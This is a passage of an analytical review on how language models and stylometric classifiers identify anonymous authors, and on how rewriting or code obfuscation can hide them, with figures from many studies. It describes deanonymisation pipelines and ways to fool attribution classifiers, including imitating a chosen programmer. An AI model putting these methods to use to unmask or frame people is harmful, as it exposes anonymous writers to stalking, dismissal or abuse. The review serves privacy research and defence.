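The full method lost 13 percentage points when the candidate pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000, and search alone lost 21. Extra candidates often move the right account out of first place but leave it on the shortlist of 100, which is probably why the full method, in which a model reads the shortlist, lost less.

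Recall at 99% precision is less stable. With all 89,000 candidates, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% in this experiment and 45.1% in their main test. An attacker who gives 400 names at that precision can make only four mistakes, so one or two confident errors can shift the threshold a long way.

Trained classifiers also lose accuracy gradually when they have plenty of material. For the most active programming contestants, Yemets and Horváth report that accuracy fell from 92.6% with ten candidates to about 70% with 1,000. A steeper fall can mostly reflect the lower odds of a lucky guess. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the accuracy of the best of three open models, given only the candidates' names, fell from 43.3% with three authors to 8.0% with fifteen. Random guessing would score 33.3% and 6.7%, so the model could hardly tell the authors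 apart in either case.

### Extending the trend to millions

Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Hacker News results, with the pool size N on a logarithmic scale:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers the result by about 9 percentage points, which gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. For the split Reddit histories, a similar line gives about 35% for a million, but it is based on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000. The team calls that extrapolation coarse and warns of large margins of error.

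Recall can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because the line eventually falls below zero. The line for embedding search crosses zero at about 7 million candidates, so the team projects 0% recall for search at 10 million. Real recall would level off somewhere above zero.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a better-founded curve. It starts with groups of people who share exactly the same clues. If four people have the same postcode and birth year, an attacker who knows only those facts has a one in four chance of picking the right person. The expected accuracy is the average of these chances over everyone in the pool. In a pool of four where two people share the same clues and the other two each have unique clues, it is (½ + ½ + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 75%.

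Their curve has two parameters. The entropy is the average information in the clues, in bits. The tail complexity describes how unevenly people are spread over the possible combinations of clues. It corrects the rule of thumb that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, which assumes that every combination is equally common. With 40 bits of entropy, accuracy over the world's population could be 99% or 45%, depending on the tail complexity.

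Predictions for larger candidate pools depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, a straight line like the one for Hacker News predicts 61% among 10,000, while the scaling law predicts 21%.

The law has no theoretical guarantee for machine-learning methods, and its errors are large when applied to them. Rocher and colleagues tested it by fitting the curve to small pools and comparing its forecasts with results for larger ones. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger, 18 for one 100 times larger and 23 for one 1,000 times larger. For the 1,000-fold increase, the forecast was little better than a number drawn at random, which missed by 29 points.

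These errors are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in Lermen's figures, because Rocher's team predicted top-1 accuracy and Lermen's team measured recall at a fixed precision. A million candidates is about 11 times the largest pool Lermen's team tested, so 45% is a reasonable guess that could easily be off by 10 percentage points. A hundred million is over 1,000 times the largest pool, so we can learn very little from the 27% estimate.

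When Rocher and colleagues applied their curve to an older neural network that attributed texts among 500 authors, accuracy fell quickly once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people. By the same method, a face-recognition system with similar accuracy among 100 people would still identify 62% of the world's population from one photograph. They conclude that searching for a comment's author among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. The Hacker News attack also draws on careers and interests, and its recall fell much more slowly. But as Rocher and colleagues point out, even a method that is right 5% of the time exposes somebody. An author can't tell from a low average whether they are among the 5%.

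The effect of a larger pool also depends on who the extra people are. Hacker News doesn't have 100 million active users, so most of the additional candidates would come from elsewhere. An attacker looking for a software engineer could immediately rule out many of them. Another 100,000 engineers would do more to hide the right one. Gloire and Mitra's model was likewise worse at choosing among researchers in the same field.

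### When one query in 10,000 has a match

Lermen and colleagues report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 has a match in the pool. If this holds, an attacker could run the method on a whole website, abstain almost every time and trust the few names it returned.

The evidence comes from the split Reddit histories. The team searched a pool of 10,000 candidates for 5,000 users who had a match there and 5,000 who didn't. They estimated T, M and F from the results, then used the formula to calculate precision at other match probabilities. They left out the tournament that ranks matches against each other, so they didn't test their strongest attack here.

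A test of 5,000 queries is too small to measure F at the level the claim requires. With a match probability of 0.0001 and a recall of 9%, the attacker gives nine correct names per million queries. Precision of 90% then allows only one wrong name per million, so F can't be much more than one in a million. But the lowest nonzero rate that 5,000 queries can show is 1 in 5,000, and a single wrong guess among them would cut the calculated precision to about 4%. The 9% result therefore implies that, at the chosen threshold, the attack made no wrong guesses for the 5,000 users without a match.

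Making no errors in 5,000 queries doesn't show that F is zero. If F were 0.0006, the attack would still make no errors in 5,000 queries about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The experiment therefore can't rule out that rate, at which the attack would give about 600 wrong names for every nine correct ones, a precision of 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that F is below one in a million, the team would have needed about 3 million queries without a match, and no errors.

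The experiment supports a more modest claim. If F is 0.0006 and we ignore wrong names for people who have a match, precision reaches 90% once about 6% of queries have a match. That is still a strong result for the field, where tests with missing authors are often tiny. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), for example, uses 100 authors in the pool and 100 outside it. A system that correctly rejected all 100 outsiders might still name someone for 3% of such authors in general.

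F also rises with the size of the pool, because every extra stranger is another chance for a false match. If F is 1% with 10,000 candidates, it will be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, with 100,000, assuming each stranger's resemblance to the author is independent of the others'. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain the author, so adding people to it helps an attacker only if they are likely enough to be the author.

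Narrowing the pool can exclude the right author. The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) first picks possible authors from a database. When it picked 20 candidates, the right author was among them 78.1% of the time, and when it picked 100, 93.1% of the time. With 20 candidates, more than a fifth of the detailed comparisons that followed therefore included only people who hadn't written the text.

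### A large test with checked answers

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often real guesses are wrong. The researchers tried to find named people in the anonymised searches that Alphabet, Google's parent company, must share with its rivals. Alphabet funded the work and checked the answers.

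The team compiled public information about 98,501 people, many of them speakers at conferences, and used a language model to look for searches they might have made. This produced 1,972 suspected matches. Alphabet confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and couldn't settle the other 761. Of the 1,620 matches with at least one record that Alphabet could check, 5.7% were right. Counting the unclear cases differently gives between 4.7% and 7.7%.

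Human review improved precision from 5.2% to 11.3%. But the automated version correctly identified 0.122% of its targets, compared with 0.045% with review, so an attacker who doesn't mind mistakes would do better without it.

d'Entremont and colleagues put the labour cost at about €105 per confirmed match, which they consider too low to deter anyone. But a real attacker couldn't ask Alphabet which matches were right, and would be left with some 17 claims for each correct one. The records were also very short, with at most three in each session, so the 5.7% shouldn't be carried over to essays or long-lived accounts.

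People who already know their target are more likely to identify them correctly. In a test of the UK's 2021 census tables, which d'Entremont and colleagues summarise, staff of the statistics office made 81 claims to have identified someone, and 49% were correct. Most of the claims were about family and friends, and an intruder can be fairly sure that such people have a record in the data.

The statistics office had deliberately relied on wrong matches for protection. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) report in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* that the office swapped some households between areas so that an intruder could never be sure a match was genuine. They took "sufficient uncertainty" to mean, at a minimum, that most claims would be wrong. The 49% from the later census just meets that standard. A low match probability gives an anonymous author similar protection, but only against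 attackers who care whether they are right.

### What a wrong match costs

Precision matters more to attackers who would lose more from a mistake. If an attacker gains G by acting on a correct match and loses L by acting on a wrong one, acting brings a net gain on average when precision exceeds L ÷ (G + L).

A stalker loses little by sending threats to the wrong person. If the stalker gains 20 times as much from a correct match as they lose from a wrong one, a precision of 5% is enough. An investigator who follows a wrong lead loses working hours and may alert the real author, but can check the lead before acting on it, so a fairly weak match is still useful. An employer who dismisses the wrong person may have to pay compensation, and the real author is still on the staff. If the employer loses nine times as much from a wrong dismissal as it gains from a correct one, it needs a precision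 of 90%. The employer risks much less by quietly passing someone over for promotion, because the employee may never find out why, so a careful employer might do that on evidence too weak for a dismissal.

None of these calculations includes the harm to a person who is wrongly named. In October 2026, strangers mistook a graduate student for one of the men accused in a rape lawsuit because the two had the same first and last names. The student had never attended Cornell, the university involved. Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect*, describe abusive messages to the student's phone and threats to friends and family. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) reports that others with the name also received threats.

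The case involved no stylometry, but someone wrongly identified as an anonymous author might find it even harder to clear their name. The student could point to the university they did attend, but it is difficult to prove that one didn't write something, particularly if a computer has found the style similar. Data protection law applies to such mistakes, since the UK regulator's guidance, the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, treats an inference linked to a person as personal data even when it is false. The person therefore has legal rights over the claim, but these won't stop people who have already seen it from believing it.

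### Why a shortlist can do harm

*Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* recommends a shortlist of candidates to avoid committing to a single wrong author. With 100 candidates, its best method ranked the right author first 77% to 86% of the time and in the top five 90% to 95% of the time. But if a text has one author, at least four of the five people on the list did not write it. If the author is missing from the pool, none of the five did, and a list of fixed length does not show that the author is missing.

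Being listed as a likely author can itself be harmful, because an investigator may question the people on the list, search their accounts or tell their employers. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* shows that this risk is spread very unevenly. It counts how often five neural networks placed each of 111,396 Reddit users among a text's ten most likely authors. With one general-purpose network, the most frequently listed user appeared 39 times as often as they would if all users were listed equally often. With the network that was best at finding the right author, its most frequently listed user still appeared almost ten times as often.

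People whose writing was close to the average were the most likely to be wrongly listed as possible authors. On Reddit, the networks were also worse at matching these people to text they had written.

An investigator can use a shortlist fairly if they then choose between the people on it with evidence that wasn't used to compile it. Suppose an agent lists ten engineers because each, like the writer of an anonymous post, worked in a particular city and left a particular company in a particular year. Discovering that one of them worked in that city and left that company adds nothing, since the same is true of the other nine. A record showing that only one of them attended a meeting described in the post would be evidence that this engineer wrote it, provided the agent hadn't already used the meeting to draw up the list.

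## Whether rewriting can hide an author

Authors rarely control who will try to identify them or what evidence an attacker can find, but they can rewrite a work before they release it. Rewriting has to remove whatever identifies the author without changing the meaning of a text or the behaviour of a program. The result also has to be usable, because editors can't act on a garbled review and programmers can't maintain garbled code.

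How well a disguise works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. Suppose a writer normally uses *whilst* but changes every instance to *while*. A classifier trained on the writer's undisguised work may attribute the altered text to someone else. But an attacker who suspects the change can make the same substitution throughout the reference corpus and retrain the classifier, which will then rely on the writer's other habits. Tests against an attacker who doesn't adapt therefore measure a disguise's best-case performance.

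### Disguising prose by hand

In early tests, people hid their style better than software did. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) asked people who knew nothing about stylometry to disguise their writing or imitate another author. Disguise reduced the accuracy of the methods of the time to that of random guessing, and imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time. Machine translation into other languages and back lowered accuracy only slightly and often changed the meaning. Translation software has improved since, but it can still copy short sentences and misspellings unchanged.

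Those attackers didn't adapt to the disguise, and the volunteers only had to keep it up for short passages. Someone who posts under a pseudonym for years has to avoid their usual writing habits in every post. Few people would manage that by hand, so later researchers tried to automate it.

### Removing personal facts with a language model

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used two language models in turn to hide personal facts such as age, income and location. One model tried to infer these facts from a text and explained which clues it had used. The other rewrote the relevant passages to remove the clues or make them vaguer. The models then repeated the process on the new version. The study did not cover writing style.

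In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4, acting as the attacker, inferred 86.7% of the facts about the commenters correctly from their original comments. This fell to 66.3% after a commercial masking tool had removed names, places and similar items, and to 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. GPT-4 protected the commenters better in two rounds with explanations of the clues than in five rounds without them. An ordinary paraphrasing model gave hardly any protection, because it changed the wording but kept the facts.

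Rewriting worked best on precise facts. GPT-4 could infer the author's city in 24.6% of cases after masking, but in only 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting. It could still infer the country in 46.1% of cases after rewriting, but the city is the more dangerous clue because it narrows the candidate pool much more. In a study with 50 people, participants found 93% of the rewritten comments usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones.

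GPT-4 both rewrote the text and carried out the final attack, so a more capable attacker might find clues that GPT-4 missed. Staab and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee against such an attacker or against one with background knowledge.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested an attacker with background knowledge. They split patient descriptions from medical exam questions into single statements and gave the attacker three reworded statements from each description. The attacker searched the sanitised records for the closest match, and a language model judged how much of the original description the matched record still contained.

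| Treatment of the records | Right record found | Original information left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Commercial masking tool | 79% | 74% |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 70% | 67% |
| Staab's method, three rounds | 54% | 47% |

Xin and colleagues emphasise the 74% score after masking, but untouched records score only 85% on the same measure, so the masking tool removed about 11 points. Staab's method removed 38 points, yet the attacker still found the right record more than half the time.

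Staab's method left so much because it looks for a fixed list of eight attributes, which doesn't include a patient's symptoms or test results. Sanitising and paraphrasing had a similar weakness. An attacker found the right record 61% of the time by knowing the first three statements in a description, which usually include age and sex, and 80% of the time by knowing the last three, which are often test results. As in the Netflix simulation, the attacker's knowledge came from the target record, so these rates are probably higher than an acquaintance with a vague memory would achieve. The attacker was also trying to identify the person a record describes, who may not be its author.

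Differential privacy protected the records far better. A small language model was trained on the records, with noise added during training, and then wrote artificial ones. Only 8% to 10% of the original information was left. But the artificial records were less useful for answering exam questions than no patient description. Another model answered 41% to 42% of the questions correctly with them, compared with 44% with no description and 69% with the original records. The noise caused much of the damage, since records from the same small model trained without it allowed 61% correct answers. The noise might do less damage with a larger model.

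*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) concludes that sanitising free text either fails to protect people or removes almost all of the text. That is too pessimistic for casual comments, which lose little when a city is replaced with "my town". It is more accurate for medical records, whose readers need the details that make a patient recognisable.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

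Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text can hide its author from models that name authors from memory. They had Gemini 4 Argon revise each text twice to make the style less identifiable while preserving the meaning. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors, and the team averaged the results for the two versions.

| Texts | Attacker | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
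| Private reviews | Both models | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public reviews | Both models | 21% to 24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting eliminated almost two thirds of the correct answers on private reviews but only about a tenth of those on papers, most likely because more of the identifying evidence in a paper is content that the rewriter has to keep. A paper's authors can change every sentence, but they must still state the problem, describe the method, report the results and cite the work they build on. Opus 5.5 could often name an author from the title and abstract alone, and a faithful paraphrase contains the same information.

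A reviewer has more freedom to change the text, because the editor needs the objections but not the reviewer's favourite phrases, asides or way of ordering a complaint. The sharp fall in re-identification on private reviews suggests that these habits had identified many of the reviewers, though the team didn't separate the effect of style from that of small details lost in rewriting. Rewriting helped less on public reviews, perhaps partly because some of them cite the reviewer's own papers, and a rewriter told to keep the content would probably keep those citations.

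Rewriting also protected well-known writers less. Of 34 stories by writers Opus 5.5 was very familiar with, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Plots and themes may be enough to identify a famous novelist.

The 15% for private reviews comes from the reviews of only six researchers, so it depends heavily on how recognisable those six are. The attacking models also weren't told that another model had rewritten the texts, and their instructions asked for a human author. This may have lowered the figure, since models named the author of only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written.

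A real attacker could often find out that a text had been rewritten. In another of the team's tests, the best models correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 77% to 81% of documents where a model had written or edited a person's ideas. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could ignore the style and ask who would make these arguments, or could rewrite the known samples in the same way before comparing them. Nobody has published such an attack on these reviews. The defence could also improve. Argon rewrote the texts without learning whether an attacker could still recognise the author, and Staab's experiment shows how much such feedback can help.

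### Misleading a classifier with a few lines of code

Software can check that a rewritten program still gives the same output. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, used this to build a tool that automatically disguises a program's author. The tool makes changes that preserve what the program does, such as turning one kind of loop into another, moving a declaration or printing a result with a different function. It chooses among them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs. The search tries sequences of changes, checks the classifier's confidence scores for each resulting program, and explores further the sequences that shift the prediction away from the true author.

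On contest programs by 204 people, this search reduced the accuracy of Caliskan-Islam's random forest from about 90% to 1%, and that of a neural network by Abuhamad's team from about 88% to 1%. In most cases it changed fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines. The single changes that Dipongkor and colleagues tested on language models usually failed, probably because the team hadn't used the classifier to choose them.

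The search could also make a program look like the work of a chosen person. With two samples of the target's code, it succeeded in 77% of attempts against the random forest and 81% against the neural network. Fifteen students and professionals who were asked whether a program had been altered were right 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An anonymous programmer could therefore avoid detection by framing someone else, and a classifier's answer is poor evidence against anyone who denies having written a program.

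The disguise is less reliable without access to the classifier's scores. Quiring and colleagues tested imitation without that access by searching against a substitute classifier, which they had trained on other programs by the same people. The imitation succeeded against the original random forest 52% of the time. That is still a serious weakness in the classifier, but an author who needs to stay hidden can't rely on a disguise that fails about half the time.

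### Why misleading a classifier isn't anonymity

A wrong first guess may still leave the author exposed. If a classifier gives one person a confidence of 0.7, the true author 0.6 and two others 0.1 each, its first guess is wrong, but anyone who checks the top two names will find the author. Horlboge and colleagues therefore adopted a stricter goal, *k*-anonymity, from database research. A program is *k*-anonymous if the classifier gives the true author exactly the same confidence as at least *k* − 1 other people and no single person has the highest confidence.

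An author usually doesn't know which classifier an attacker will use, so the ideal would be a program that is *k*-anonymous for every possible classifier. The team proved that no tool can achieve this for all programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that such a tool exists, and that it never changes what a program does. Give it one program by Alice and one by Bob.
2. If the two programs do the same thing, the tool has to turn them into exactly the same text. Otherwise someone could build a classifier that looks for the remaining difference and names Alice or Bob accordingly.
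3. If the two programs do different things, the tool can't turn them into the same text, because identical programs behave identically.
4. Anyone could then find out whether two programs are equivalent by running the tool on both and comparing the results. But no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the tool can't exist.

The proof requires protection against every possible classifier, including one built by someone who already knows how the two disguised programs differ. Real attackers seldom have that knowledge. The result rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that an attacker will identify a given program's author.

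To compare imperfect disguises, Horlboge and colleagues defined an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. It considers a group made up of the true author and the *k* − 1 people whose confidence values are closest to the author's:

uncertainty score = 1 − (highest confidence in the group − lowest confidence in the group)

For example, four candidates might have confidences of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with *k* set to 3. If the true author has 0.6, the group's values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.5. If the true author has 0.2, the values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A score of 1 means the author is indistinguishable from the others in the group. As a rule of thumb, the team asks for a score above 1 − 1/*n* with *n* candidates, which is about 0.967 for 30.

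A fairly high score can be misleading if a classifier spreads its confidence across many candidates, so the score has to be read together with the accuracy. With 30 candidates, a classifier might assign 0.16 to the true author and about 0.03 to each of the others. The score would be 0.87, yet the classifier would identify the right person. The random forest in the team's tests behaved somewhat like this. Its average score on undisguised programs was 0.84, although it identified the author 69% of the time.

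### Thirty developers and four disguises

The team tested four disguises on C programs by 30 people who had each solved the same eight contest problems. They first removed comments and standardised the layout, so that no classifier could rely on either. The disguises were:

- **Normalisation.** Thirteen rules replace names, reduce the variety of data types and simplify control structures. The code stays readable.
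- **Imitation.** This is the search by Quiring's team.
- **Stunnix.** This commercial tool scrambles names, constants and text but keeps the program's structure.
- **Tigress.** This much stronger tool restructures the whole program and makes it incomprehensible to a human reader.

An unaware attacker trained the classifiers on ordinary code. An aware attacker applied the same disguise to the known samples and trained on those, adding the originals for normalisation and imitation. The table gives the random forest's accuracy, then the neural network's. A random guess would be right 3% of the time.

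| Disguise | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69%, 75% | – |
| Normalisation | 20%, 15% | 53%, 53% |
| Imitation | 12%, 5% | 69%, 56% |
| Stunnix | 37%, 39% | 63%, 50% |
| Tigress | 3%, 3% | 25%, 12% |

Every disguise helped a great deal against an attacker unaware of it, and Tigress reduced both classifiers to guessing. Retraining brought both classifiers back to at least 50% accuracy on every disguise except Tigress. Imitation gave no protection against the retrained random forest.

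The figures for the aware attacker make normalisation look weaker than it probably is, because half of the programs to be attributed in that test were undisguised. If the random forest still attributed 69% of those correctly, it must have attributed about 38% of the normalised ones correctly to average 53%, which is still more than ten times the rate for guessing.

To find out what Tigress had left behind, the team removed one piece of a program at a time, applied Tigress again and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. They found four kinds of clue across the different disguises:

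- **Text in the program.** Tigress hides messages by generating them while the program runs, but the number and size of the generating routines still show how many messages there are and roughly how long.
- **Included libraries.** Programmers habitually include certain libraries, and Tigress copies the contents of these into the program, where a classifier can recognise them.
- **Calls to library functions.** Tigress hides the functions' names but not the number and types of the values passed to them.
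- **Overall structure.** All the disguises except Tigress keep the way a programmer divides up the work.

The team then padded the messages to a minimum length, included every standard library in every program, and added a call to each library function that anyone in the dataset had used. With these changes, the aware attacker's accuracy fell to 7% with the random forest and 6% with the neural network. The uncertainty score reached the threshold for the random forest and narrowly missed it for the neural network.

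So strong protection is possible, but the team could find and remove the clues only because they had access to the attacker's classifiers. They also knew every library function used in the dataset. A developer facing an unknown attacker has neither advantage. Tigress also doesn't help an anonymous contributor to a public project, because colleagues have to read the code before they accept it. It suits someone who releases a finished program and doesn't need it to be maintainable.

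### Rewriting programs with GPT models

A language model might produce a readable rewrite in a different style. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten Java samples in 16 ways each. Their random forest was about 95% accurate on unaltered code, but it failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's rewrites and 29% of GPT-4's.

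The researchers could test 80 of the rewrites inside the original projects, and only 46 compiled and passed all the tests. Most of the others failed to compile, often because the model had renamed something that the rest of the project referred to. Only eight of the 80 both worked and hid the author.

These figures are weak evidence of what a developer could do now. Both models are old, and a current one that could run the tests itself would probably break far fewer programs. Pordanesh and Tan also trained their classifier to recognise the project a piece of code came from, not the person who wrote it. A rewrite that has to work inside a project must keep many of the project's names and functions, so evading this classifier may be harder than hiding a programmer. On the other hand, the classifier was not trained on rewritten code, and Horlboge's tests show how much an attacker can gain from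 training on disguised samples.

### Whether everyday AI assistance already hides authors

Many people now have a language model polish their writing. If this makes everyone's prose more alike, it might make authors harder to identify even when they aren't trying to hide.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that prose is becoming more uniform in its complexity. The researchers had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. Where the change was statistically significant, the variance of a measure of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose, though not significantly. The researchers also found that variance in stories, local news and abstracts had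 declined since ChatGPT appeared, though other changes over the same period may have contributed.

A fall in variance doesn't show by itself that authors have become harder to tell apart. Suppose that author A averages 10 on some measure and author B averages 20, and that each author's texts typically stray from the average by 5. The total variance is 50, half of it from the difference between the authors and half from the variation within each author's work. Polishing could change this in two very different ways:

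| | Averages of A and B | Typical variation | Total variance | Can the measure separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 10 and 20 | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Every value moves halfway towards 15 | 12.5 and 17.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | As well as before |
| Both authors' averages become 15 | 15 and 15 | 5 | 25 | No |

In the second row, the variance falls by 75%, but the authors are as easy to tell apart as before. In the third, it falls by only 50%, but the measure becomes useless for identification. Sourati and colleagues measured total variance, so the 21% to 50% drop they found doesn't show which of these happened. Complexity is also only one of the many habits a classifier can use.

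The team also tested more directly whether polished texts reveal their authors' traits. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, gender and political affiliation, and the average F1 score fell by about 6 percentage points when a model had polished the text. The score for age fell most, from 35% to 26%, which is barely above the 24% expected from guessing. The score for gender fell only from 69% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers were trained on unpolished writing, so they correspond to Horlboge's unaware attacker, and retraining them on polished samples might recover some of the loss.

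Polishing also made the classifiers more likely to misjudge writers as older, male or Democratic. An attacker who uses inferred traits to narrow the candidate pool could therefore exclude the real author and focus on people who better fit the polishing model's style.

None of this hides the content of a text. In the same study, 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Lermen's agents, which search for employers, degrees and projects, would find nearly the same clues in a polished post as in the original. The author is better protected if the model also supplies the ideas, because less of the text then comes from the author. That may be another reason why models named so few of the reviewers whose reviews a detector labelled as AI-written.

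Polishing text with a model protects an author less if most people in the candidate pool write without help, because using a model then sets the author apart. An employee who has a chatbot rewrite an anonymous complaint may remove their own style from it, but if only three people in the office write that way, the employer can narrow the search to those three.
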